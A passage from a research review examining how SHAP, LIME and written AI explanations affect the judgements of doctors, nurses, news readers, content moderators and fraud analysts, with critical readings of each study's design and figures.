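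Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. Two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand, so some agreement was to be expected. Because the interviews used only one plausible case, they can't show whether doctors would notice a faulty prediction or a misleading chart.

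Several participants wanted additions, such as normal ranges and changes over time. Normal ranges would fill a real gap, because SHAP's baseline is the average prediction, not the prediction for a healthy patient. Of the 173 records behind this model, 95 came from patients whose heart failure had worsened. If the average came from these records, a bar that lowers the risk might mean only that a blood value was better than usual for heart patients. Someone reading quickly could think the value was normal.

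Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, surveyed staff at an Irish clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. Eight of the 28 staff replied. Seven of them said they would not use a system that gave no explanations, but the replies also showed some uncertainty about how to understand the SHAP force plot they were shown. The researchers replaced the plot with a bar chart and added sentences describing each feature's effect, as one respondent had suggested.

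Engineers in a mineral-processing project showed less interest in attributions than the cardiologists did. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to comment on explanations of recommended settings for an ore-grinding machine. The experts kept skipping the breakdown of SHAP values to look for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, couldn't follow the section on what the values meant. The researchers removed the raw values, rounded the other numbers and put a one-sentence summary first.

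That was informal feedback from three people, but it suggests a reason to be cautious about the cardiologists' enthusiasm. Haas and colleagues asked participants a series of questions about each explanation, so everyone had to study the chart, whereas a doctor with a full ward might skip it.

### Nurses who used SHAP at work

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan through 2023. Managers drew up the shifts by hand for the first six months and used new software for the next six. The software first predicts how much work each nurse can take on, using a model made of many decision trees. The prediction is based on 18 features, such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime. A separate program, the optimiser, then assigns the shifts, subject to rules about staffing and rest. Nurses could open SHAP explanations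 on their own screens, after an hour's training in using the software and reading SHAP.

Of the 156 nurses, 82 (53 per cent) viewed the explanations regularly, defined as at least once per scheduling cycle. Nurses who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.456). If the relationship is linear, differences in viewing could account for at most about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction (0.456² ≈ 0.21). The explanations may not have caused the higher satisfaction, because satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look at them, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge.

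The nurses also got better schedules, which met 88 per cent of their preferences, up from 72 per cent. Novices made up 27 per cent of the nurses, and their share of the night shifts fell from 42 to 27 per cent. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but the nurses got the new schedules and the explanations at the same time. Without a comparison group that got only the schedules, nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed.

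Shia and colleagues nevertheless argue that nurses would probably not have kept using the system without SHAP. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted the system, so at least 66 of them did not regularly view the explanations.

In a survey, 122 nurses said that SHAP helped them understand their shifts, while 82 viewed it regularly. Occasional viewers may account for the difference. But the survey measured perceived understanding, and the researchers list the lack of a comprehension test as a limitation.

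A test would have been especially useful here because SHAP explained only the first part of the software. It could show a nurse that a low fatigue score had raised her predicted capacity for work. But the software might have assigned her Saturday night because the only other qualified nurse had reached the limit on consecutive shifts. That reason comes from the optimiser, so SHAP values for the workload model would not show it, and a nurse who read the chart correctly could still be wrong about why she was working that night.

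Managers used the explanations to settle disputes. One reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules, and said that when someone questioned an assignment, "I can show them the SHAP explanation." All eight managers and 21 of the 24 nurses interviewed described transparency as a way to resolve conflict. Complaints may have fallen because the schedules were fairer, as the figures on night shifts suggest, or because nurses found it hard to argue with a chart they could not check. Eleven of the 24 nurses still described some frustration when the software overrode their preferences.

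### Why engineers remain the main users

The nurses were unusual because they had not helped build the model whose explanations they read. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use at the organisations they interviewed. Engineers read the explanations in five of these, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three.

Several obstacles kept organisations from showing explanations more widely. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could have revealed private information from the training data. Explanations also often conflicted with experts' judgement, and some organisations had an expert check them before users saw them. One company that used Shapley values complained that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Such a mismatch can mean that the explanation is unfaithful to the model, but it can also mean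 that the model has learned something foolish. Users would need to know about the second case, so an expert who removes every surprising explanation may remove the most useful ones.

Developers have since come to use SHAP widely. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites 193 million downloads of the SHAP software by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a package that generates counterfactual explanations. Download counts include repeated and automatic installations and don't show who reads the results.

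*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held between December 2023 and September 2024 with 15 data scientists, engineers and researchers who work on language technology. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, for tasks that included detecting hate speech and misinformation. Eleven of the 15 said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their purposes. The interviewers recruited people with experience of explanation methods, so the interviews can't show how many organisations use such methods.

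Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations were used mainly for debugging, but most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted to justify a model's output, often to win the trust of users or clients or to comply with regulations. Attributions are harder to use for justification than for debugging, because the person being convinced usually knows less about the method than the presenter. Interviewees reported that explanations they found meaningful could be unclear to project partners and clients. Technical staff could also struggle to interpret explanations. For example, an engineer working on a model that made decisions about medical texts understood the method but lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether the highlighted words made sense.

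## Experiments on judging news

Most readers can recognise the name of a news agency or an emotional phrase, so non-specialists can judge the words highlighted for a news classifier more easily than those for a medical one. The highlighted words can show that the classifier has learned something other than whether news is true. Researchers have also tested whether highlighting helps people judge articles, mostly with imitations of LIME and SHAP. Ordinary readers judged news better with an AI's advice, but it is much less clear that highlighting improved on the advice alone.

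### What the words give away about a classifier

*NELA-GT-2019* (2020) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 1.12 million news articles from 260 outlets. The dataset combines ratings from seven assessment sites to label each outlet, and every article inherits its outlet's label. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore score well by identifying an article's publisher.

In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) trained two models to separate reliable from unreliable news: logistic regression, a readable model with a visible weight for each word or short phrase, and DistilBERT, a neural network. On new articles from outlets in the training data, logistic regression was 84 per cent accurate and DistilBERT 91 per cent. On articles from outlets absent from the training data, their accuracy was 74 and 75 per cent. The neural network's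 lead shrank from nearly eight points to one, which weakens the case for using an unreadable model for this task.

The researchers also used the readable model to check SHAP. The model's fifty most important features included the names of eight outlets, with the Russian agency TASS third and the Associated Press seventh. The researchers then ranked the same model's features by their average SHAP value, ignoring the sign. Of the eight outlets, only TASS made the top fifty, at number 30. Many of the features that only SHAP ranked highly were everyday words like "in", "it" and "during". Bašić and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be poor at exposing bias in text data.

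The two rankings measure different things, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. A word's weight shows how much the word matters when it appears, while the average size of its SHAP value over all articles also depends on how often it appears. Suppose "tass" has a weight of 5 and appears in 1 per cent of articles, while "said" has a weight of 1 and appears in half of them. If the model only uses whether a word is present, the average size of the SHAP value is about 0.10 for "tass" and 0.50 for "said". In an article that mentions TASS, however, the SHAP value for "tass" is almost 5. A developer looking at the overall ranking could therefore miss the agency's name, which a journalist looking at that one article would probably see in a strong colour.

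Other classifiers have similar faults. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for detecting misinformation, took 100 articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times* and made half of them false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. The classifier it tested could not tell the altered articles from the originals, but it was less likely to label Reuters articles true than *Times* articles, apparently because it was responding to house style. In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025), SHAP showed that a disinformation classifier relied on the names of people and organisations and on badly processed words, rather than on anything an expert would look for.

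A flag can also be wrong when its highlighting is strong. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) used SHAP to compare two detectors of biased news. One detector produced stronger attributions for neutral text that it wrongly flagged than for biased text, so an editor who trusted the flags with the darkest highlighting would have been misled.

Developers can act on such findings, but someone judging a single article learns little from seeing "tass" highlighted, because the top of the page already names the source.

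### Highlights or written reasons

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments to include journalists. The participants were 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Everyone judged eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI. The researchers deliberately gave two items the wrong rating, labelling one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

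One group saw only the rating and basic details such as the source and date. A second group also saw a readability grade and two kinds of highlight, yellow for statements relevant to the article's truthfulness and cyan for emotional language. A third group saw a free-text explanation instead. The researchers added the highlights by hand, so the experiment tests coloured text as a format and is not direct evidence about LIME or SHAP.

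| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The AI's accuracy was 0.75, so crowdworkers who adopted every rating would have scored the same. The actual crowdworkers did better, so they must have overruled some of the wrong ratings. Journalists gained almost nothing, but they were already more accurate than the AI. They might respond differently to a system more accurate than they were.

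The crowdworkers' improvement combines all three groups, including people who saw no explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text helped crowdworkers most, bringing them close to the journalists. Their main evidence is that crowdworkers did significantly worse than journalists when both saw highlights, but not when both saw free text. This evidence is weak because one group had only nine journalists and the other had ten. The gap between crowdworkers and journalists was also not significant when neither saw an explanation, though it came close (p = 0.06). Comparing crowdworkers who had free text with crowdworkers who had only the rating would be a better test of the explanations.

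Even if free text did help more, the reason may be its content rather than its format. The researchers drew on sources such as the summaries on Snopes, a fact-checking site, and the free-text explanations could include facts that were not in the article. People who read them were in effect getting part of a professional fact-check, while the highlights added no new facts. The researchers describe the free-text explanations as an idealised version of what a future system might write.

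Both crowdworkers and journalists followed the AI less when its rating was wrong, and journalists followed wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. The two wrongly rated stories were clearly true or clearly fake, to make the errors easier to notice, so people might follow wrong ratings more often on difficult stories. Schmitt and colleagues warn that free-text explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Participants' trust ratings rose with both kinds of explanation, but the comparison of wrong and right AI ratings pools everyone in each profession, so it cannot show whether free-text explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong rating than the rating alone did.

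*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment again. Both papers report 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and their test statistics for perceived usefulness and understanding are identical. Counting the 406 participants twice would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The later paper also reports that accuracy varied more among people who saw free text than among those who saw the other versions, although their median was higher. In response to open questions about what else they wanted, 20.3 per cent of participants who had seen only the rating asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 10.0 per cent of those who had seen highlights and 8.3 per cent of those who had read free text. Highlights therefore satisfied people's curiosity about the AI nearly as well as free text did. When asked how they usually decide whether an article is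 reliable, about 69 per cent mentioned the reputation of the source. Far fewer mentioned language or emotional tone, which a classifier given only the article must rely on.

### Mock-ups of LIME and SHAP

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, tested displays that look like LIME and SHAP. They showed 180 crowdworkers in the United States 12 political headlines, half of them true, each with a label from an automated fact-checker. One of the six groups of 30 saw only the label. Three also saw word weights in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention (a quantity inside some neural networks that researchers often display as shaded words). The other two also saw social media comments or excerpts from other news articles.

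The researchers drew the displays themselves, without using a real classifier, and gave the three word-weight versions matching scores so that participants would react to the design rather than to differences in the numbers. Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from false to true, and the researchers converted the answers into an agreement score with a maximum of 4.

The average score was 3.49 with the SHAP mock-up, 3.24 with the label alone and 3.21 with attention. LIME did not differ significantly from the label alone. Since the mock-ups displayed matching scores, SHAP's advantage over attention probably comes from how it looked. Lim and Perrault point out that the attention display used a single colour and did not show which way each word pushed the prediction, so it may have been less persuasive. None of the explanations changed how willing people were to share the headlines.

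People's scores also varied less with LIME (standard deviation 0.39) and SHAP (0.44) than with the label alone (0.57). The researchers take this as a sign that people relied on the explanations, and count it as a benefit.

Agreeing with the fact-checker is a benefit only if the fact-checker is right. The researchers describe their score as agreement with the fact-checker, but they calculated it by comparing each answer with the truth. The two are the same only if the fact-checker never made a mistake, which seems to have been the case here, so the experiment can't measure overreliance. If SHAP's bars make people more willing to accept a label, they could raise scores when the label is correct and lower them by as much when it is wrong.

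Two later papers, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), cite work by Lim and Perrault for the claim that such explanations can lead people to rely on demonstrably wrong advice. The second paper dates that work to 2024. If the cited work is this experiment, it does not support the claim.

One participant called the LIME mock-up "very cluttered", while another found it simple and easy to use. Two participants warned that people who learn how the fact-checker weighs words could rephrase false stories to get past it. In response, the researchers suggested that platforms might keep word weights for their own staff and show the public written explanations or examples instead. A fact-checker that relied on evidence from outside the text would be harder to fool by rewording, but it would also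 need a different kind of explanation.

### Explanations that go beyond the wording

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, compared two kinds of explanation, both written by GPT-4o. Content explanations covered a claim's grammar, tone and structure. Social explanations covered the speaker's job, political party and record of accuracy, and the setting in which they made the claim.

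For example, Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, said that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. The claim was true, but the content explanation listed its absolute "No" and vague phrasing as reasons to doubt it. The social explanation gave reasons to believe it: a governor would be expected to know the state's rules and would have reason to be accurate at a news conference.

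In the first study, 213 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19. Some saw one kind of explanation and some saw both. When people saw both, the two explanations either matched or conflicted on whether the claim was true.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% | (not asked) |
| Content explanation | 73% | 4.39 |
| Social explanation | 71% | 4.55 |
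| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.84 |

Explanations of wording seem to do well here, but the people in the first row had no help from an AI, unlike the baseline groups in the other experiments. The researchers left the AI's final verdict out of every version so that people would think about the explanations, but each explanation still indicated whether the claim was true or false. The researchers asked people which it indicated, to check that they were paying attention. The 15-point gain from content explanations therefore includes the benefit of getting advice. Schmitt and colleagues and Lim and Perrault gave everyone the advice and varied only the explanation, which is a fairer test of what an explanation adds.

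People also rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone, although they gave fewer correct answers when they saw them. As in the earlier experiments on satisfaction, people's ratings did not show which explanations helped them most.

A second study, with 231 people, included political claims as well. People saw the two explanations one after the other. When these agreed, between 69 and 78 per cent of answers were correct, depending on the topic and on which explanation came first. When they conflicted, only 22 to 35 per cent were correct. People who saw no explanation were right 48 per cent of the time about COVID-19 and 56 per cent about politics, and random guessing would have given 50. Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations brought no significant improvement, but this understates the problem, because people seem to have sided with the wrong explanation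 more often than not. Each claim had either an agreeing or a conflicting pair of explanations, so some of the difference may be because the claims with conflicting pairs were harder.

Agreement between explanations is also an unreliable guide. In the larger pool from which the researchers drew their claims, GPT-4o's final verdict was right for 44 per cent of the claims whose explanations agreed and 87 per cent of those whose explanations conflicted. In the experiment itself, the agreeing explanations probably pointed to the right answer in most cases, since they do in the published examples and people did so well with them. The experiment shows that agreement is persuasive, so a system that forced its explanations to agree could make people more confident in its mistakes.

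Neither kind of explanation included evidence about the claim itself, and some participants complained about this. Warren and colleagues provided such evidence in an experiment with 208 crowdworkers. They saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that the model had used, which they could click to open. Some also saw a free-text explanation of the verdict, and others saw a free-text explanation of the model's uncertainty. The researchers varied whether the verdict was right.

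Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right, how certain it was, or which explanation they had seen. They used the documents less when they had a free-text explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

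This fits what fact-checkers said they wanted in interviews, but the evidence was unusually easy to use because the researchers had already found the documents and put them on the same screen. In an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people had to follow links to the sources, and they opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

In a small pilot, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To get them to consider the AI, the researchers asked instead whether people would use its prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Someone with good evidence and enough time may have little use for an explanation of the AI.

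### What the four designs show together

| Experiment | What the explanation contained | What the comparison group saw | Was the AI ever wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Highlights made by hand, or reasons with outside facts | The AI's rating | Yes, on two of eight items |
| Lim and Perrault | Mock-ups of word weights, comments or news excerpts | The AI's label | Apparently not |
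| Gong and colleagues | Written comments on wording, speaker or both | Nothing from the AI | Yes, at least one explanation in each conflicting pair |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty | The verdict, certainty score and documents | Yes, by design |

None of these experiments showed people LIME or SHAP values from a working classifier. The closest result is the quarter-point gain from the SHAP mock-up, with a fact-checker that was apparently always right. Real attributions would probably do worse than the imitations. Schmitt and colleagues knew which stories were true when they chose what to highlight, and they marked whole statements worth checking, yet their highlights did not clearly improve people's judgement. A classifier like the one trained on NELA-GT-2019 might instead highlight text such as "tass" or "read more", which is unlikely to help.

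Two older experiments had similar results. According to Schmitt and colleagues, Mohseni and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations, including attention-based word highlights, helped people adjust their trust in a news-review system to its limitations but did not improve their performance. According to Warren and colleagues, Linder and colleagues found the same year that attributions and examples had little effect on how well people judged claims.

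The more promising results come from explanations that contain information from outside the text: facts from a fact-check, the speaker's record or the documents themselves. Each result has a weakness. Schmitt and colleagues changed the format and the information together, Gong and colleagues found no clear advantage for social explanations over content ones, and the preference for documents is self-reported. But the experiments differ enough in design that they don't share a single flaw. It also makes sense that outside information, which even accurate word weights cannot supply, would help people decide whether a claim is true.

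The evidence on journalists comes from 27 people, nine of whom saw highlights. The journalists judged news well without the AI and about equally well with it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from highlights, and none of these experiments tested whether an explanation would save a journalist time.

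## Experiments on content moderation

A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's written policy, usually within seconds. On large platforms, software removes the posts it flags with high confidence. Trained moderators judge the other flagged posts, the posts that users report, and appeals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 moderators at Snapchat, who averaged about 18 seconds per post. Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest averaged 45. An explanation that takes long to read will slow moderators down, even if it is accurate.

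The explanation also has to relate to the policy. Hate speech rules typically depend on who a post targets, whether the policy protects that group, and what the post does, such as threaten or dehumanise. One of Calabrese and colleagues' examples is "immigrants are parasites". LIME or SHAP might give "parasites" the largest weight. From this a moderator can learn that the word raised the score, but not that immigrants are the target or that the comparison breaks the rule against dehumanising speech. A moderator can easily work that out in this example, but it is harder when a post quotes an insult to reject it, or is abusive without containing an abusive word.

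### Policy rules and tagged phrases at Snapchat

Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 posts, 800 with each of three displays. One display showed only the post. Another added the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke. The third marked phrases in the post and labelled their roles in the violation. In the example above, it would label "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

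| Display | Change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower | Moderators who said they used it consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | 0.02 seconds (not significant) | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Tagged phrases | 1.34 seconds faster | 9 | 3 | 15 |

The tags cut the average time by 7.4 per cent, which would come to about 35 minutes over eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing. All three moderators who slowed down with the tags had seen that display first, when they were still getting used to the posts. Each display came first about equally often, so practice should not have distorted the averages much.

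Neither display changed accuracy significantly. Overall accuracy is a weak test here, because a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90 per cent. The results for the harmless posts are more informative, because the researchers gave those posts false tags. For example, "Women like me are scum? Shut up" rejects an insult, but its false tags left out the one marking "Shut up" as disagreement. Moderators were not significantly less accurate on harmless posts with these tags than with no explanation. Each moderator saw 80 harmless posts per display, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

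In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the tags. Some criticised the incorrect tags, and moderators stressed that they still had to read the post for context. In their daily work, they were usually unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, or a lack of cultural context, and marking words in the post doesn't explain them or supply that context.

The tags came from human annotators, and the researchers then added errors so that 80 per cent of the explanations were correct. The best available model did much worse, scoring 53 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false tags, so the time saving is an upper bound on what automatic tags could have achieved at the time. The experiment also didn't test LIME or SHAP, which can mark words but not label their roles. No display had plain highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the role labels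 saved the time or whether marking the important phrases would have been enough.

### Plain highlights

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested plain highlights with 480 crowdworkers. The red highlights came from a model built to select the text it relies on, not from LIME or SHAP. Participants estimated what share of other people would call a comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong, to test whether highlights help people overrule a bad prediction.

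Highlights did not make people more accurate. People who saw the model's prediction were right 52.5 per cent of the time without highlights and 52.4 per cent with them, while people who saw neither were right 54.4 per cent of the time. Among people who saw the prediction, highlights cut the time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds, but people who saw neither took 10.2 seconds. The highlights seem only to have saved the extra time that people spent weighing the prediction against their own opinion.

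When people saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated a comment's toxicity in 35 per cent of answers, up from 28 per cent, and overestimated it in 13 per cent, down from 18 per cent. Carton and colleagues suspect that people focused on the red words and neglected the rest of the comment. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words worked about as well as those from the more sophisticated model.

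*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested real LIME output with 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. They judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech, six of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME's highlights, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation, an edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not flag.

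The LIME group was significantly more accurate than the counterfactual group, but the researchers report no significant advantage over having no explanation. The published averages for the two explanation groups, 47.6 and 46.5 per cent, are too close to match the reported effect size, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the averages are roughly right, both groups did slightly worse than a coin flip. The researchers had chosen tweets that the classifier was unsure about, and a test this hard is weak evidence of which display helps. Both kinds of explanation also made people slower.

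LIME's clearest benefit was emotional. On a scale from 6 to 30, people's negative feelings rose by 1.7 points during the task with LIME's highlights and by 3.4 points with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole insult. If so, negative feelings rose less because people read less, and Carton and colleagues give the same reason for the missed toxicity.

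Negative feelings rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants who saw the counterfactuals and by 1.7 points among the others who saw them. The others took longer, at 349 seconds for the 12 tweets compared with 257. People who saw counterfactuals also moved further towards agreeing with stereotypes about Asians than people who saw no explanation. One counterfactual removed the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet but left in an insult to Chinese people. It correctly showed what would change the classifier's output, but readers could have taken it to mean that the insult was acceptable.

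These effects on feelings and attitudes need to be replicated before a platform relies on them. Five measures and three displays gave 15 possible comparisons, even before the researchers separated Asian and non-Asian participants. Three were significant, none strongly, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

### Stating the implied stereotype

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested free-text explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. For example, a post that tells a woman to let one of the boys carry something because it is too heavy for her implies that women are physically weak, but it contains no offensive word to highlight. In the study, 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts and chose one of four actions, ranging from allowing the post to blocking it.

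| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by the researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

Only the researchers' own explanations improved accuracy overall. All three kinds raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Zhang and colleagues argue that people were thinking more carefully, and that the extra time is justified to a degree when the stakes are high. But naming the targeted group, which takes one or two words, added about four seconds, nearly as much as a full explanation, without improving overall accuracy.

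The researchers' explanations also revealed much of the answer, because they always correctly indicated whether the post was toxic. People who read them still got that basic distinction right only 80 per cent of the time. The gain may therefore come from following good advice rather than thinking harder about the post.

GPT-3.5's explanations of some of the subtle posts were wrong. It explained "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website" as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites, missing the implication that people there marry their relatives. Of the people who read this explanation, 40 per cent classified the post correctly, compared with 55 per cent of those who read none. GPT-3.5 classified 60 per cent of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 classified 80 per cent correctly. Models have improved further since 2023, so the results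 for machine-written explanations are probably out of date.

### Persuasion by wrong explanations

A fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't, for each of 100 tweets. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Tweets originally labeled not hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation. The average was 3.64 when people read a short argument that the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 when they read one that it wasn't. When they read both arguments side by side, the average was 3.14, almost the same as without an explanation.

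Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20 per cent of the tweets. This probably overstates the effect, because different people rated the tweets in each round and each label was the majority view of only three raters. Some labels would have changed even without explanations. Because the raters changed between rounds, the experiment shows that explanations shifted the average rating, but not that any individual changed their mind.

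Showing people arguments for and against also seems to help them resist a wrong AI suggestion about which rule a post breaks. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 members of the public in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each one broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46 per cent of those shown a single suggestion still chose the right one, compared with 74 per cent of those shown arguments for and against. When the AI was right, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Plausible mistakes, where the AI picked a closely related law, misled participants most.

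Arguments on both sides take time to read, however. When the AI was right, the median report took 236 seconds with them and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. A Snapchat moderator spends 18 seconds on a whole post, though reporting involves more steps than moderating. In Wang and colleagues' study, the longest pairs of arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them never scrolled to the end.

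### Real attributions and professional moderators

No published experiment appears to have tested real LIME or SHAP output on professional moderators. Calabrese and colleagues tested hand-made tags on professionals, while Nguyen and colleagues tested real LIME highlights on crowdworkers. More recently, Sekwenz and colleagues studied members of the public, and *MoMoE* checked its explanations against the system's own records without trying them on moderators.

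*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined SHAP's output for a toxicity classifier, also without testing how moderators read it. SHAP highlighted insults in comments that the classifier correctly flagged. In some comments that the classifier wrongly flagged, SHAP highlighted a swear word or a political term that was harmless in context. A moderator would see a red word in both cases and would have to read the comment to tell them apart, as they would without SHAP.

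Highlights may be more useful for deciding when to trust a classifier than for judging single posts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write rules for when to trust one, such as accepting its flags only on comments that contain a particular slur. Writing a good rule requires knowing how the classifier treats a word, and highlights give some evidence of this. Reddit moderators already write similar keyword rules for AutoModerator, though without a classifier.

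The crowdworkers' rules produced a higher share of correct flags than the classifier alone. The explanations came from the model itself, not from LIME or SHAP, and helped people find rules more efficiently. The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments, and on Reddit comments, combining rules with the classifier did no better than keyword rules alone. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of the classifier in a real Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

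## Experiments with fraud analysts and clinicians

At online retailers, a model gives each order a fraud score, approves the safest orders, rejects the most suspicious and leaves the rest to fraud analysts, who spend about a minute on each. In two experiments, the same three analysts saw LIME and SHAP explanations of real orders. In 2021, the explanations seemed to undo some of the harm caused by showing analysts the score, but in 2022 they were no more useful than lists of random features. Experiments with doctors have used more varied tasks and explanations, and most of the benefit has usually come from the prediction itself.

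### Three analysts and a fraud score

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the analysts review orders in three stages. At first the analysts saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address and the billing email. The second stage added the model's fraud score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which uses the older Saabas method for decision trees. Each explanation used ordinary language to list the six features with the largest attributions, with red for features that raised the fraud score and green for features that lowered it.

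Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were most accurate with the details alone, when they were right 62 per cent of the time. With the model's score, their accuracy fell to 51 per cent. With explanations, it was between 56.5 per cent (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7 per cent (SHAP), but none of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The analysts were faster with the model's help, as the average time per order fell from 60 seconds to 45 with the score and to between 43 and 50 with the explanations.

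The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and SHAP shared 41 per cent of their listed features, or between two and three out of six. LIME also listed the same feature for 90 per cent of the orders. A feature that appears on nearly every order does little to help an analyst tell orders apart, and the analysts rated LIME less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods.

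### Real fraud rates and placebo explanations

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but with orders they had not seen. Four of the researchers had also worked on the original experiment. This time 15 per cent of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague instead of deciding themselves.

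The researchers also measured mistakes in money. They estimated that missing a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. They put the cost of blocking an honest $100 order at $80, based on a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing a customer who would have spent another $300. They used these costs to calculate the share of possible revenue lost through the analysts' mistakes. The estimates are rough, and the researchers settled on them after the experiment, using sales data and conversations with the analysts.

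The other addition was a pair of placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed features that nobody would use to detect fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. Without placebos, an improvement with SHAP would be hard to interpret, because analysts might think harder when they have something extra to read.

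| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Time per order | Fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 9.7% |
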